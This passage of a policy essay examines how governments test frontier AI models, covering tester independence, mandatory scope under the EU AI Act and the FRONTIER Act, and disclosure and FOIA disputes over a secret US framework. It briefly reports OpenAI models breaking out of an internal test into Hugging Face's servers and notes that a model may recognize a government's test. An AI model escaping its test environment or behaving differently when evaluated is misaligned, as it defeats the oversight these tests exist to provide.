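But such rules can make it easier to silence a tester. In January 2025 Trump removed three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programs, and left it without a quorum. If an AI testing board needed four votes out of five to publish a finding, a president could stop all publication by dismissing two members.

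Congress could make publication automatic and require four votes of the board to withhold a finding. Dismissing board members would then make it harder to suppress results. The automatic release would have to be a short summary that omits any instructions for an attack, because a board with vacancies might not have the four votes to withhold them.

### Federal research centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes changes to the reviews under Executive Order 14409. Its main objection is that the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

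Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. Universities or nonprofits run these centers mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centers run by the nonprofits MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. The federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

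Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement follows FedRAMP, a federal program in which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies authorize their use. NIST would also consult the heads of the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. In the earlier example of two regional banks, the rejected bank could then point to the criterion it met.

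The proposal deals well with dependence on developers. The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centers don't rely on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Their staff are not federal employees and are harder for a president to dismiss than the head of an agency.

It does less to limit political control. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA and is Anthropic's opponent in court, would choose the assessors. A research center that depends on defense contracts might hesitate to call a Claude model safe while senior officials were calling its developer a security risk. People also move between these centers and the government. Chris Fall spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE before he took over the government's testing center, MeriTalk reported.

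Two changes would make the arrangement more independent. Congress could have several departments share the choice of assessors, so that no single department could exclude a center for reporting an unwelcome result. The assessors could also send their written conclusions to an inspector general or a congressional committee at the same time as they send them to the NSA. The NSA's director could still overrule the assessors, but there would be a record of the disagreement outside the Pentagon.

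### A second tester abroad

A foreign tester can check a domestic one because it answers to different politicians. The earlier example, with its invented numbers, illustrates how much this could help. Suppose again that an outsider sees a 30 percent chance that the American tester will clear a well-connected developer regardless of what it finds, and that it has just cleared the developer's model. Suppose also that the British tester is just as capable, reports its findings honestly, and makes its mistakes independently of the American tester.

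| What the British tester does | Probability that the model is dangerous | Probability that the Americans would have cleared it regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test the model | 4.1% | 33% |
| Also clears the model | 0.4% | 31% |
| Flags the model | 43% | 53% |

If a British test also finds the model clean, the model is about nine times less likely to be dangerous than the American result alone would suggest. If the British test disagrees with the American one, that is a serious warning about the model and a reason to investigate the American tester. Without a British test, an outsider can't tell whether the two would agree.

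The table exaggerates the benefit if both testers tend to make the same mistakes. A model that recognizes one government's test may well recognize the other's. American and British evaluators also carry out joint exercises, including one that NIST lists among its recent work. Working together can improve both teams' methods, but a real cross-check would require them to test the same version of the model separately and record their results before comparing them.

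The check also fails if one government controls the other's access to models. Cairncross's office asked for new American models to be kept from UK AISI, a request the administration has reportedly dropped. According to The Information, Cairncross was already helping to manage the American center when his office made the request. One White House official could therefore have influenced both the American test and the timing of the British test that could have contradicted it. Nothing shows that he used this position to hide a result.

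Letting Americans test first can be reasonable, since a model that finds flaws in government networks is dangerous to share before officials have fixed those flaws. A short delay with a fixed limit would give officials time to do so and still let the British test before release. An open-ended delay would let the US government postpone British testing whenever the American results suited it.

British officials may also hesitate to embarrass an ally whose companies they want to attract, so a clean British result on an American model is weaker evidence than a British warning. They still have reason to keep testing, because a foreign government can't assume that the American center's priorities match its own. NIST says the center's duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

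The EU AI Office could provide a third opinion that is harder to block, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to models sold in Europe. A developer would still have to provide that access even if the White House asked it not to.

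## Mandatory scope: rules that fix which models are tested

Mandatory scope is a legal rule that fixes in advance which models must be tested, what they must be tested for, and when. It limits the choices of developers, who might keep a dangerous model from being tested, and of officials, who might exempt a friend's model. But a rule that looks strict can still leave most of those choices to developers and officials.

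### What the rule has to specify

A rule needs a trigger that determines which models or companies it covers. A dangerous ability would be the most direct trigger, but governments often learn of an ability only after a developer has trained or even released the model, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Many laws therefore use computing power instead, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while American proposals usually set the threshold at 10²⁶. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

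De Mooy calls computing power a screen rather than a definition of risk. A developer can stop just short of a computing threshold, use more efficient methods, or add abilities after training with little extra computing power. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures hacking ability directly, but a developer can't know beforehand whether its model will qualify. De Mooy suggests following the example of the export rules for encryption, under which officials published technical thresholds so companies knew their obligations but kept their assessment methods secret.

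The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It counts the computing power a developer uses for later changes as well as for the original training. But the official in charge may only raise the computing threshold. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year and fall below the threshold, and the official could not lower it to cover the model.

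The bill also classifies developers by their revenue and AI spending over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that checks AI systems against set criteria. A company with no affiliates and almost no sales would fall outside both tiers, even if it had spent $20 billion on a model for its own use.

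A rule must also specify when a changed model counts as a new one. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version that evaluators examined. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification," such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, if the change "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This condition is nearly circular, because someone has to assess the change to know whether it needs an assessment. The bill gives the government 180 days to write clearer criteria.

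Internal use matters because a developer may run its most capable model privately for months, during which the model could escape control or be stolen. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use in its risk plans, incident reports and emergency orders. The EU's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, and they largely exclude models that a company uses only for its internal processes.

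Compulsory testing can still cover a narrow list of risks. The FRONTIER Act covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that such definitions leave out the more common harms of AI. The bill also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government," so the definition would leave out risks from lawful use by a developer's largest political customer.

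Finally, a rule needs deadlines and penalties. A yearly audit is slow for this industry. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, and at that pace a developer could release four models between audits. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could also afford the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year.

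### Voluntary, de facto mandatory and mandatory testing

Voluntary, mandatory and de facto mandatory testing differ in what happens to a developer that refuses. If testing is voluntary, the developer loses only the benefits of taking part, such as free security advice. If it is mandatory, the developer breaks a law and faces the penalty set by that law. Testing is de facto mandatory when no law requires it but officials can still punish a refusal, for example by canceling a contract or restricting exports.

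A voluntary program can become mandatory in practice without any threat. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that creates a pilot program for up to five verifiers. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If insurers came to expect the certificate, going without one might become too expensive.

### The dispute over licensing without a statute

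Critics of the Trump administration say it has created a licensing system that Congress never approved. The Center for American Progress argues that the president now controls the standards for frontier models, who gets early access and when companies may release them, though no single step created this system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political right. It adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements.

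The government denies this. The president's order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a White House official said that OpenAI did not need permission to release GPT-5.6. Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing, because it invokes no statute that would allow it.

Under a licensing system, a company must normally apply beforehand, officials can refuse, and the company faces a penalty if it goes ahead anyway. The US has an advance review but no published duty to apply. The export controls of June 2026 showed that officials can take a model off the market. The best test would be a leading developer of closed models openly declining the review and releasing its model anyway, but no such case is publicly known. Until there is one, "de facto mandatory" fairly describes the review for the few companies at the frontier, while "licensing" somewhat overstates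 the evidence.

The lack of a statute hurts developers. A company that is refused a license can usually demand reasons and appeal, but a company that receives a worrying phone call has no formal decision to challenge. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown to outsiders, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

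Some critics want the government to have more formal power. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created a workable framework for regulation but should have made it mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says officials should be able to block unsafe models but calls the present system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc."

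### Current laws and bills

| Law or bill | Status | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; main enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers test their own models and reduce risks; they give access if the Commission asks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit of catastrophic risk |
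| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Verifiers that apply for state designation | Nothing from developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Public reports; risk plans and yearly audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Public reports, incident reports and licensed verifiers |

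None of the enacted laws in the table requires a state evaluator to test every frontier model before release. Neither does the FRONTIER Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. These laws and bills mostly require a company to test itself or let a private body examine it.

The EU comes closest to compulsory government testing. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied with the law, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine developers that refuse access up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict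 or withdraw a model.

But the Commission decides when to use this power, so the law does not fix which of the developers subject to testing are actually tested. Enforcement began only on August 2, 2026, and there is little record yet of how the Commission uses its powers. If it tested one American developer and not another, outsiders would still need to know its reasons.

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of the American laws, though companies have until 2028 to prepare. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier developers. California's SB 813 lets verifiers earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. The designation could help a developer choose a good verifier, but the law doesn't require any developer to hire one.

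The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the US testing center a basis in statute. Its director would license the verifiers and receive reports of serious incidents, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and demands for data.

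The FRONTIER Act, by the same two sponsors, gives these jobs to a new under secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still before House committees in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it the most promising proposal so far because it relies on licensed verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law.

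The bill sets firmer rules for which companies must be examined than for how verifiers examine them. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods for the under secretary to approve, so two verifiers could test similar models in quite different ways, and their results would be hard to compare.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its summary names the Illinois law among the targets. Developers would no longer face conflicting state rules, but if the Commerce Department enforced the federal law weakly, no state could compensate with a stricter law.

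Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. It would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a biological weapon or cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The Next Web reported in October that evaluators would need no license and that officials would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. A high standard of proof makes it harder for a hostile government to invent a reason to punish a developer. It also suits Anthropic, which officials had recently forced to withdraw two models, and it could prevent officials from acting on a serious but uncertain danger.

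### China's compulsory tests

Since 2023, China has required developers to assess generative AI services and register them with the government if the services are open to the public and could influence public opinion. The rules exempt systems that a company uses only for research or its own work, but their scope is otherwise wide, and developers can't opt out.

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how registration turned into licensing in China. Officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values." Loesel writes for the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, and uses China as a warning, but China's own standards clearly show that the testing has a political purpose. A 2024 technical standard directs developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test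 questions covering political content as well as discrimination and other risks. When testers draw 1,000 of these questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

Registration therefore gives some evidence about whether a model will embarrass the government, but very little about whether it can break into a computer network. The Chinese regulator is also part of the state that controls political speech, and it has no independence from the country's leaders. British and American testers have their own interests too, but outsiders can learn more about a Chinese open-weight model's hacking ability from their tests, because those tests measure that ability and other researchers can repeat them. A mandate makes a result more credible only if the test measures the relevant danger and the tester is free to report what it finds.

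### Whether a mandate makes results more credible

The case for mandatory scope depends on three claims:

1. Selective participation distorts what the public learns from testing.
2. A legal rule removes that selection.
3. Officials will apply the rule evenly.

The reasons given earlier for accepting the claim about distortion are good, but nobody has measured the effect in AI. The distortion is probably greatest for models that only the developer's staff can use, because outsiders can't test them at all.

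A rule removes discretion over testing only for the models it covers, and developers can adjust to avoid it. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer might stop training at 9 × 10²⁵. It might also split one large release into several changes, each too small to count as a substantial modification.

Exemptions can give officials back the choice of which models to test. The EU lets a developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. This is sensible for a large but harmless model, but it also gives a well-connected company a decision to lobby about. De Mooy proposes a public log for a related kind of waiver, in which officials excuse themselves from reporting on their reviews. A similar log of developers' exemptions would at least show who had received them.

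There are also so few frontier developers that a threshold can be set to exempt a particular one. Suppose five companies qualify as very large under the FRONTIER Act, and the president's closest ally among them has spent $12 billion while the others have each spent more than $13 billion. The under secretary could exempt only that company from verification by raising the spending threshold to $13 billion. The bill requires public comment, a published explanation and a delay of at least 180 days, which makes such a change harder to hide but doesn't prevent it.

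The third claim is the weakest. The studies of American securities and bank regulators described earlier all concerned mandatory rules, yet companies that had political connections or lobbied still faced less enforcement. So mandatory rules alone don't prevent favoritism.

An unevenly enforced mandate might still be better than none. In the earlier invented example, the half of developers with hidden political protection withheld 72 percent of their models and the rest 52 percent, or 62 percent overall. Now suppose that a law makes testing compulsory, with an expected penalty of 0.6 on the same scale, but that officials never enforce it against protected developers. Every unprotected developer complies. Let m be the average quality of the models that protected developers still withhold. With a testing cost of 0.2 and protection worth 0.2, they withhold every model below m + 0.4, and the average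 quality of those models is half that cutoff:

m = (m + 0.4) / 2, which gives m = 0.4

Protected developers therefore withhold 80 percent of their models from testing, and the overall share of models withheld falls to 40 percent. The public learns more in total, but all the untested models now belong to companies with political ties.

Loesel's more basic objection is that officials can demand concessions if companies need the government's approval before they can earn money from a model. Officials might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel writes that such a checkpoint "will inevitably become a tool of political power," and recommends continuing the voluntary tests at the Commerce Department instead.

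Loesel published this warning in May 2026. A month later, while testing was still voluntary, the department used an existing export law to take two Anthropic models off the market. Voluntary testing had not stopped officials from using other powers as a checkpoint, so the warning is a good reason to limit every power to block a model but a weaker reason to reject compulsory testing. A legislature could require developers to submit models for testing without letting the testers or their superiors stop a release. Officials would then have less to bargain with, but a developer could release a model that had failed.

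### Limits on the power to block a model

If a government can block models, procedural rules can make that power harder to abuse. De Mooy wants each review to have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Officials would have to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a short delay, and give written reasons. A developer could appeal to a different authority.

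Courts have required similar protections when officials license speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films because it lacked them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists four safeguards that such a system needs under the First Amendment's protection of free speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

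The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act include a version of each:

- The Secretary of Commerce may restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."
- A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
- Each order must state its basis and what the developer has to do to end it.
- The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and then go to federal court.

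This would be a large improvement on the June 2026 export controls, which came with little explanation under a law that exempts such decisions from the usual rules for judicial review. But the standard is looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. A risk can therefore count as imminent even if the catastrophe itself is not close. A secretary who disliked a company could argue that almost any very capable model met this definition.

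The time limits are also long compared with how quickly developers release new models. A provisional order followed by a final one could together last 135 days, longer than the 84 days between Mythos 5 and its successor. A developer might win in court only after the model had lost most of its commercial value.

The bill makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to restrict a model under export law by citing another reason, such as concern about foreign users. Congress would have to limit the export power as well to close this gap. The Center for American Progress recommends disclosure and judicial review for every restriction on a model, whatever legal authority officials use.

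A burden of proof also gives the government a reason to keep its testers credible. In the earlier numerical example, the probability of danger after an adverse finding fell from 67 percent to 24 percent when the tester was suspected of being hostile to the developer. A judge who required danger to be more likely than not could uphold an order at 67 percent but not at 24 percent.

### How far the First Amendment protects models

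Whether the four safeguards are constitutionally required depends partly on whether an AI model is speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model's help. Mark (2025) summarizes the same research in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* and calls it a starting point.

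Legal writers disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI models. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's answers are hard to understand as messages from one human to another, since the developer and the user may both reject them, but accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a strong claim to full protection because they are models of expressive activity. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building First Amendment safeguards into any licensing system anyway. This seems wise, because the safeguards help guard against favoritism even if the Constitution doesn't require them.

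The legal standard also depends on what a test examines. If a rule doesn't depend on what a model says, Mark and Scher expect courts to ask only whether it is substantially related to an important government interest. A test that looks for instructions for a biological weapon does depend on what the model says, so it might have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government could probably meet that standard for weapons, since the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech that helps terrorist groups, but it would have much more difficulty defending a test of a model's political opinions. American developers therefore have some legal protection against the kind of test China uses, but only if they are willing to sue a government that may also be a major customer.

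Mark and Scher add that Congress would need to provide clear authority for any approval system, because courts are skeptical when agencies claim major new powers under old laws. Open-weight models may be even harder to regulate. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them.

### Protection against leniency

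Most of these procedures protect developers from officials who are too harsh, but do much less to protect the public from officials who are too lenient. A government that wants to help a friendly developer can let the review period run out, which makes the model available by default. The burden of proof also doesn't matter if the government never brings a case. Someone other than the favored company therefore needs a way to object.

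The FRONTIER Act would help somewhat by letting state attorneys general who opt in receive the audit reports and seek penalties for violations of the reporting and verification rules. Because they answer to different voters, at least some would probably be willing to act against a president's allies. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But only the secretary could issue an emergency order, and the bill's summary lists no penalty for a secretary who ignores the referral.

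## Disclosure: what outsiders need in order to check the tester

Anyone who wants to object to a lenient or unfair test first has to find out what the tester did. Disclosure means giving information about a test to people outside the government and the developer. It can range from a one-line verdict to the messages that officials and the developer exchanged.

### Eight layers of disclosure

| Layer | What outsiders would see | Risk it helps expose |
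|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The rules for choosing models and trusted partners, and for judging a flaw | Favoritism, if officials bend a rule for one company |
| Coverage | Which models the tester examined, requested without success or left out | Selective participation |
| Access and time | The version tested, the safeguards removed, and the number of days and attempts | Selective participation and favoritism, if one model got an easier test |
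| Methods | The tasks, tools and scoring | Capture, if the tester has adopted the industry's own benchmarks |
| Results | Scores with their margins of error, including inconclusive ones | Capture or politicization, if bad news goes missing |
| Dissent | Written disagreements among the testers, and changes to drafts | Capture or politicization, if managers overrule specialists |
| Decisions | What officials did about the findings, and why | Favoritism |
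| Contacts | Meetings, calls and messages between officials and developers | Capture and politicization |

Outsiders can learn little about most of these risks from results alone. Two clean reports can look the same even if one tester had 20 days with the safeguards off and the other had two days with the public version.

A list of tested models, by contrast, contains no technical detail but can show outsiders which results were withheld. In the earlier invented example, an honest tester examined 1,000 models, cleared 865 and flagged 135, of which 90 were dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 more models that nobody tested, 100 of them dangerous, and that the tester's superiors publish every clean result and suppress every adverse one. Without a list, an outsider sees 1,135 models with no report, and 190 of them, or 17 percent, are dangerous. With a list, the outsider can identify the 135 models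 that were tested but have no report, and 67 percent of those are dangerous. To disguise the adverse results, the superiors would have to suppress many clean ones too.

Governments rarely publish dissent, but there are precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration's public files on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug it approved in 2021, include a review in which one of its own statisticians argued that the evidence was too weak.

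### The halt in American test reports

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the US testing center to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. It came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

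Rivalry between agencies is another possible reason. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work the center was already doing. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the government would still get the findings even if the public didn't.

Despite the halt, the center and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, in July. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A report on a Chinese model can reveal a tester's methods just as a report on an American one can, so the need to protect methods doesn't explain why this report appeared and the others did not. Confidentiality promises to American developers might explain it better, because anyone can download Kimi K3 without signing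 an agreement.

Members of both parties objected. In his June letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd argued that the center's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible," according to his office. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why officials had blocked reports and why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements. He also cited reports that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the center was supposed to study both under the administration's own AI plan and publish "as appropriate." He asked for answers by September 1.

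On November 8, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research, three months after the framework the order called for was finished. A White House official had told Axios in September that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing, so the pause has no clear end date.

### The secret framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not release the contents. The order classifies the cyber benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios points out in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the order does not require publication either.

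Even the companies that previewed the framework the next day have had to rely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph it, Axios reported. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean." Companies that did not attend know even less, and Semafor reported concerns that they may not volunteer for review as a result.

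Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in early August about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Mark Warner, one of the five, is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members regularly read classified material. Security concerns could justify keeping the standards from the public, but are a weaker reason to keep them from Warner.

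Twenty-eight organizations asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials may need to withhold some portions for security. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, so the request did not come only from the president's opponents.

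### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This law lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. The group sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on September 1.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the participants, the criteria for access and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark. It argues that secrecy prevents every ordinary check, because Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review an action they can't identify, and a company can't find out why officials excluded it.

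The complaint also contrasts the government with private evaluators. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. OpenAI had invited both evaluators, so they were not fully independent, but outsiders could compare two accounts within about six weeks.

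The government first responded to Protect Democracy's request with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the pages revealed little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

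On October 30 the government said it had found 30 records on the narrowed request, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page. It did supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes:

| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
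| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. In August, however, an official had described the framework as unclassified. Both statements may be true, because officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but a judge could reasonably ask when and why they classified this one.

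Outsiders can still learn something from the index. The messages about trusted partners begin on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who got early access before they had finished the rules. The government said it drew the partners from the developers' confidential customer lists. If so, an organization that was not already a customer may have had no way to be considered. The only record the government cited on its legal authority is the draft order, which predates the final one the president signed.

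As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the ruling might come too late to affect the models now under review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* notes that the government's backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. A developer working at Anthropic's recent pace could release two new models in that time.

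### British and European practice

UK AISI publishes much more. Its reports on cheating, sabotage and Mythos 5's behavior describe how it ran its tests and what might have gone wrong, which gives critics something to check. But in 2024 it said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and release only some results. That May it published findings on five models under color names, such as Red and Purple, so readers could learn how capable leading models were but not whether the institute had treated any particular company gently.

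British disclosure is weakest on coverage and contacts. The public learned from journalists that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 and that the White House had asked American companies to delay sharing their models. The institute could have published a short notice that it had not received the model, which would not have exposed any test.

European law combines strict confidentiality with some compulsory disclosure. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and the effectiveness of its inspections. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to regulators, who need not tell the public. The act also requires the Commission to publish an updated list of the models that pose systemic risk, so outsiders can see which models the strictest rules cover. To know whether the Commission applied those rules evenly, they would also need a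 list of the models it had tested.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep some test details secret. If a report said that a model completed five steps of making a dangerous virus and failed at the sixth, a would-be attacker would learn which step still needed human help. Publishing an unpatched jailbreak would help attackers even more, because anyone can copy it.

Developers can also train for a published test. If a tester's 200 dangerous prompts were public, a developer could teach its model to refuse them, and the model might still answer reworded versions. The developer might do this by accident if the prompts ended up in its training data. A published capability threshold has a similar weakness, because a developer could keep its model's score just below the threshold.

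The names of trusted partners are also sensitive because a spy who wanted to use an advanced model might find it easier to break into the least secure of the roughly 100 organizations with early access than into the developer.

Finally, companies may share less with a voluntary program if they expect their secrets to become public.

These are strong reasons to protect exact tasks, unpatched flaws and some names. They do little to justify hiding the length of a review, the criteria for trusted partners or the legal basis of the program, since an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing these. An adversary could combine many harmless details into something useful, but officials could use that argument to withhold almost anything, so someone outside the agency should decide whether it applies to a particular document.

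### Ways to disclose part of the record

The tester can set its criteria before a test and prove later that it kept to them, even if the criteria have to stay secret. It would write down the thresholds, tasks and number of attempts, and publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string computed from its contents. Changing one character of the file would produce a different hash, and in practice nobody can work out a well-protected file from its hash. A judge who later received the file could have the hash recomputed and confirm that officials had not moved the threshold after learning whose model was close to it. The hash can't show whether the original criteria were fair.

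To discourage training for the test, the tester can publish some tasks and keep others of equal difficulty secret. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of 200 public prompts and 80 percent of 200 secret ones. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The 10-point gap is nearly three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the tester should rely on the score from the secret prompts.

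Testers can also delay publication. Google's security team Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI tester could likewise publish its findings once the developer fixes the flaw or a deadline passes. Some results, such as a working recipe for a biological weapon, would remain dangerous after any delay, and the tester could publish just a summary of those. Outsiders would still have to trust whoever wrote the summary, so someone independent has to compare it with the full results.

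A reviewer with a security clearance could read the test logs, drafts and emails, then state publicly whether the tester's summary was accurate and whether similar models got similar treatment. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation has a comparable role, reading secret material and writing reports on the law for Parliament and the public. People would have little reason to trust the AI reviewer's findings if the officials under review could choose or dismiss the reviewer, or edit the report.

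Courts and legislators can read sealed records too. Under FOIA, a judge may examine withheld documents in private, which would not take long for a seven-page framework. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and legislators may be lenient toward a president from their own party. If the tester had to send its records to committee members from both parties, at least some readers would have a reason to look for mistakes.

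### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The best-known evidence on public grades comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring many restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Inspectors might simply have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They estimated that the grades reduced these admissions by 20 percent.

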